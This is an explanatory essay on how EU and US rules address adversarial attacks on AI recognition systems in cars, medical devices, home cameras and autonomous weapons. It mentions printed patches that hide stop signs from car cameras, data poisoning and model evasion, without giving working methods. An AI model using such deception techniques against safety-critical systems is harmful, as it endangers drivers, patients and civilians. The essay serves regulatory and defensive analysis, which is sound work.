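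The passage on attacks, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires makers to take measures, "where appropriate", against corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The last item covers adversarial examples, and its wording does not limit it to digital changes.

The article doesn't define what level is appropriate. A maker would have to state its model's accuracy, but the article doesn't clearly require a figure for accuracy under attack, the weak point of the malaria model that Hasan and colleagues tested.

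*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and examines what researchers would need to do to measure compliance. A 2025 version of the paper distinguishes errors caused by adversarial attacks from errors caused by changes in ordinary conditions. Article 15 also treats faults and attacks separately. A maker therefore shouldn't use good results in rain or poor light as evidence that its camera resists a patch designed to fool it.

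### Which products it reaches, and when

Article 15 of the AI Act applies directly to high-risk AI in medical devices, but not in cars. This is because the Act's first annex divides existing product laws into two sections. Medical device laws are in Section A, while vehicle and civil aviation laws are in Section B. Very little of the Act applies to products under Section B, so the EU has to write similar requirements into the vehicle and aviation rules instead.

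The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), keeps this division. It also moves machinery to Section B and requires matching rules for high-risk AI in machinery to apply by 2 August 2028. For Section B laws in general, its introduction says only that they will include such requirements "in due course". A car camera therefore won't automatically come under Article 15 in 2028.

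The amendment also postpones the high-risk duties, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

- From 2 December 2027, they apply to the uses listed in the AI Act's third annex, which include some systems that identify people from their faces.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to high-risk AI in products under Section A, including medical devices.

The first date is 16 months later than originally planned, and the second is a year later. A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For example, a diagnostic camera first sold in July 2028 could still be on sale in 2033 without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

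This exemption could discourage makers from improving older models. If retraining a model to resist adversarial examples counts as a significant change, it might bring the whole system under the new duties.

### Medical devices

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered new submissions for connected medical devices since March 2023. The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale. It must also provide updates, list the device's software components, and show that its processes give reasonable assurance of security. The section covers cybersecurity in general and doesn't mention adversarial examples.

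FDA guidance is more specific. Mitra and colleagues report that a 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, model theft and model evasion, which means deceiving a model with altered inputs. Unlike section 524B, guidance only makes recommendations and doesn't bind makers by itself. A draft carries even less weight than final guidance, though a sensible maker would expect the FDA to ask about the risks in it.

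Mitra and colleagues also checked the public summaries of authorised devices that use machine learning. For over 65% of these devices, the maker either gave no information about how it had assessed security risks or used a method the researchers judged inadequate. No summary mentioned such an assessment until 2014, but mentions have increased in recent years. These figures probably make actual practice look worse than it is, because makers can give the FDA details that don't appear in a public summary. Many of the devices also predate section 524B.

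The researchers' more serious criticism is that current assessment methods concentrate on software and hardware flaws and often overlook weaknesses in the model or in connected equipment. For example, a maker whose device accepts other companies' cameras should check those cameras for known weaknesses before approving them.

After a medical device is sold, its US maker generally has 30 days to report an event in which the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The 30 days start when the maker learns of the event, so a missed tumour can go unreported if nobody connects it with the device.

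EU device law requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. An independent organisation called a notified body checks most diagnostic software before sale. Makers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died. The device law doesn't mention adversarial examples, so Article 15 will make the duty to guard against them much more explicit from August 2028.

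Two parts of the 2026 amendment could affect how much Article 15 adds in practice. The European Commission can limit some of the AI Act's duties where product law already gives equal protection, and must set out those cases by August 2027. Makers can also avoid an outside assessment if the product law allows it and they follow recognised standards that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Article 15's practical effect will depend largely on whether those standards cover attacks on a real camera or only attacks on image files.

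### Home cameras and other connected products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software and a data connection, including doorbells and home security cameras. From 11 December 2027, makers must not sell these products with known exploitable weaknesses, and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. A reporting duty that started on 11 September 2026 requires makers to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product.

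The law excludes medical devices, cars covered by EU vehicle approval, certified aviation equipment and products made only for defence or national security. Its fast reporting duty therefore doesn't apply to most of the equipment in which a recognition error could kill somebody. Even for a home camera, it isn't clear that a burglar who fools it with a patterned shirt has exploited a weakness in the legal sense, because the burglar hasn't broken into the camera.

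Some cameras, such as certain systems for identifying people, come under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Under the 2026 amendment, such a camera can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. According to the amendment's introduction, this works only as far as the maker's formal declaration covers the requirements of Article 15, which include protection against adversarial examples. Strong passwords and signed updates alone therefore shouldn't be enough.

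### Weapons and surveillance drones

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The July 2026 amendment doesn't change this exclusion. If a company also sells a military drone's recognition software for civilian use, the exclusion doesn't cover the civilian use, and other parts of the Act determine which duties apply.

The main public US policy is *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2023). It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to some weapons with less autonomy. It requires realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt, and designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain weapons before development and again before use in the field.

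This policy has long covered deception. The 2012 version listed enemy cyberattacks, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, according to a description the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published when it appeared. An adversarial patch on a vehicle, a pattern calculated to mislead image recognition, fits that description well. But NOTUS reports in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. A test team could therefore meet the general requirement with smoke and dummy tanks and never try an adversarial patch.

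Outsiders can't easily find out what such teams do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review or when. The directive leaves out unarmed drones, even though a false detection by one could lead to a strike by another weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the definition should include software that combines sensor data and selects targets. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, in Just Security, supports tighter definitions within the existing approach.

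The 2023 text may already be out of date. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update it by 3 September and review it every year. Separately, unpublished guidance on how US forces choose targets, approved in April, anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said that a human always remains involved in critical decisions. A person who only monitors may have less time to notice a wrong identification than one who has to start the action.

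Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States hasn't joined that treaty but requires legal reviews under its own policy. A weapon that mistakes buses that carry a certain pattern for tanks would raise the question of whether it can distinguish civilians from fighters. However, Article 36 doesn't prescribe a technical test or require states to publish their findings.

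### A car that passes its tests and then misreads a sign

A car could easily pass all its EU approval tests even if a printed patch can stop its camera from detecting stop signs. On the vulnerable car in the study by Wang and colleagues, two of six attack set-ups hid the stop sign. An authority that tested one of the six at random would have had a two-in-three chance of finding no problem.

Regulation 155 requires carmakers to monitor their cars for attacks and weaknesses, including after sale, and expects them to be able to do this with data and logs from the vehicles. But a car that fails to detect a sign has no detection to record. A carmaker might notice if hundreds of its cars had detected a sign at a junction and then all stopped doing so, but the cars would have to share their readings, and drivers have privacy rights over such data. Researchers are more likely to give the first warning,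 and the regulation does not require them to report what they find.

If a carmaker accepts that a patch on a road sign exploits a cybersecurity weakness, it must include relevant findings in its report to the approval authority, which is due at least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant". A maker that reported in January and learned of the patch in February might wait 11 months, unless it decided that the finding justified an earlier report. General EU vehicle law requires immediate action when a car presents a serious risk or doesn't conform to its approval. The maker could argue that the car still conforms because no approval test included a patched sign. The case for an immediate report would then depend on how serious the risk is.

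Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to deal with weaknesses that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", but doesn't set a number of days. If the maker's measures no longer work, the approval authority can order it to correct them. A maker that responds inadequately can lose its security certificate and eventually the car's approval. The repair would probably be a software update, and the maker must notify the authority if the update affects the car's cybersecurity performance. The authority can accept the change or ask for more tests. It should check how the camera reads ordinary signs as well as signs with patches on them, in case the repair has made it worse at reading the ordinary ones.

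In the United States, the maker would first have to decide whether the misreading is a safety defect. If it is, the maker has five working days to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and must repair the cars for free. The agency can also investigate and order a recall. A maker could object that the driver remains responsible for reading the sign, though that argument is much weaker for a car that drives itself.

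A road authority can remove the patch from one sign in minutes, but this doesn't repair the cars, and the attacker can print another.

### Is anything missing from the rules?

Critics could claim that the law sets no minimum for how well a system must resist deception, requires no independent physical test, and has no incident category for adversarial attacks. The table compares the main duties.

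| Product | Before sale or use | Afterwards | Is deception of the model named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars under UN rules | Risk assessment, maker's tests and sample tests with the authority | Report at least yearly; repair in a reasonable time | No, but interference with sensors is |
| US medical devices | Security plan and evidence to the FDA | Report serious harm and some malfunctions, generally within 30 days | Yes, in draft guidance |
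| EU medical devices | Outside check of most diagnostic software | Report serious incidents within 15 days | Yes, under the AI Act from August 2028 |
| EU home cameras | Security requirements from December 2027 | First warning of active exploitation within 24 hours | Not in the main security requirements |
| US autonomous weapons | Realistic tests, legal review and senior review of some systems | Little public information | Spoofing and decoys are, as causes of failure |

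The best-supported claim is that these rules set no numerical threshold for resistance to attack. None requires, for example, that an adversarial patch hide a stop sign in no more than 1% of approaches. The EU sets a minimum accuracy for reading speed limits, but it applies only to ordinary driving.

Regulation 155 requires the approval authority to take part in tests on an actual vehicle, but nothing requires those tests to include an altered road sign. US weapons policy also requires realistic tests, but the department that wants the weapon oversees them and can keep the results secret.

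Reports to authorities cover attacks in general terms. A car maker's yearly report must include new cyberattacks, but the rule doesn't require a separate count of attacks that deceived a model. Medical reports are filed because of a harm or malfunction, whatever its cause. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues could provide labels for the types of attack, since it separates evasion from poisoning and other attacks, but it is voluntary and sets no reporting duties. New labels would also reveal little unless devices kept the original images.

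### The case for flexible duties

Regulators have good reasons not to write a single numerical threshold for robustness into law. Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, wrote in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023) that experts had not yet agreed on how to measure a model's resistance to attack or the strength of its defences. They treat risk as the likelihood of an attack combined with its impact. They judge likelihood by whether an analyst can reproduce the attack from the published description or code, and whether a malicious person could carry it out in real surroundings. A law based only on attack success rates measured on image files would address neither question.

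Flexible duties also let makers use protections outside the model. Hamon and Junklewitz note that ordinary security measures can sometimes reduce an AI-specific weakness, though they may cost money or make the system less useful. A car that checks a map for stop signs might be safer than one with a slightly more resistant network, but its maker could not count the map check towards a threshold set for the network alone.

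A meaningful threshold would also take many trials to test. By the same calculation as for the 21 failed decal tests, a tester would need 59 independent approaches in which the patch never succeeds to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. The result would cover one patch on one type of sign in similar light, and a software update could make it obsolete. Makers might also train their models to resist the official patch but leave them vulnerable to others.

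These arguments are objections to a single permanent pass mark, but not to a compulsory test. The law could require an independent laboratory that knows the system's defences to test each safety-critical recognition function against physical attacks, such as altered road signs, and to repeat the test after major updates. The laboratory could publish the number of attempts, the conditions and the success rate while keeping the attack patterns confidential. Makers would remain free to choose their defences, and buyers could check whether a car's camera had ever been tested against an altered sign.
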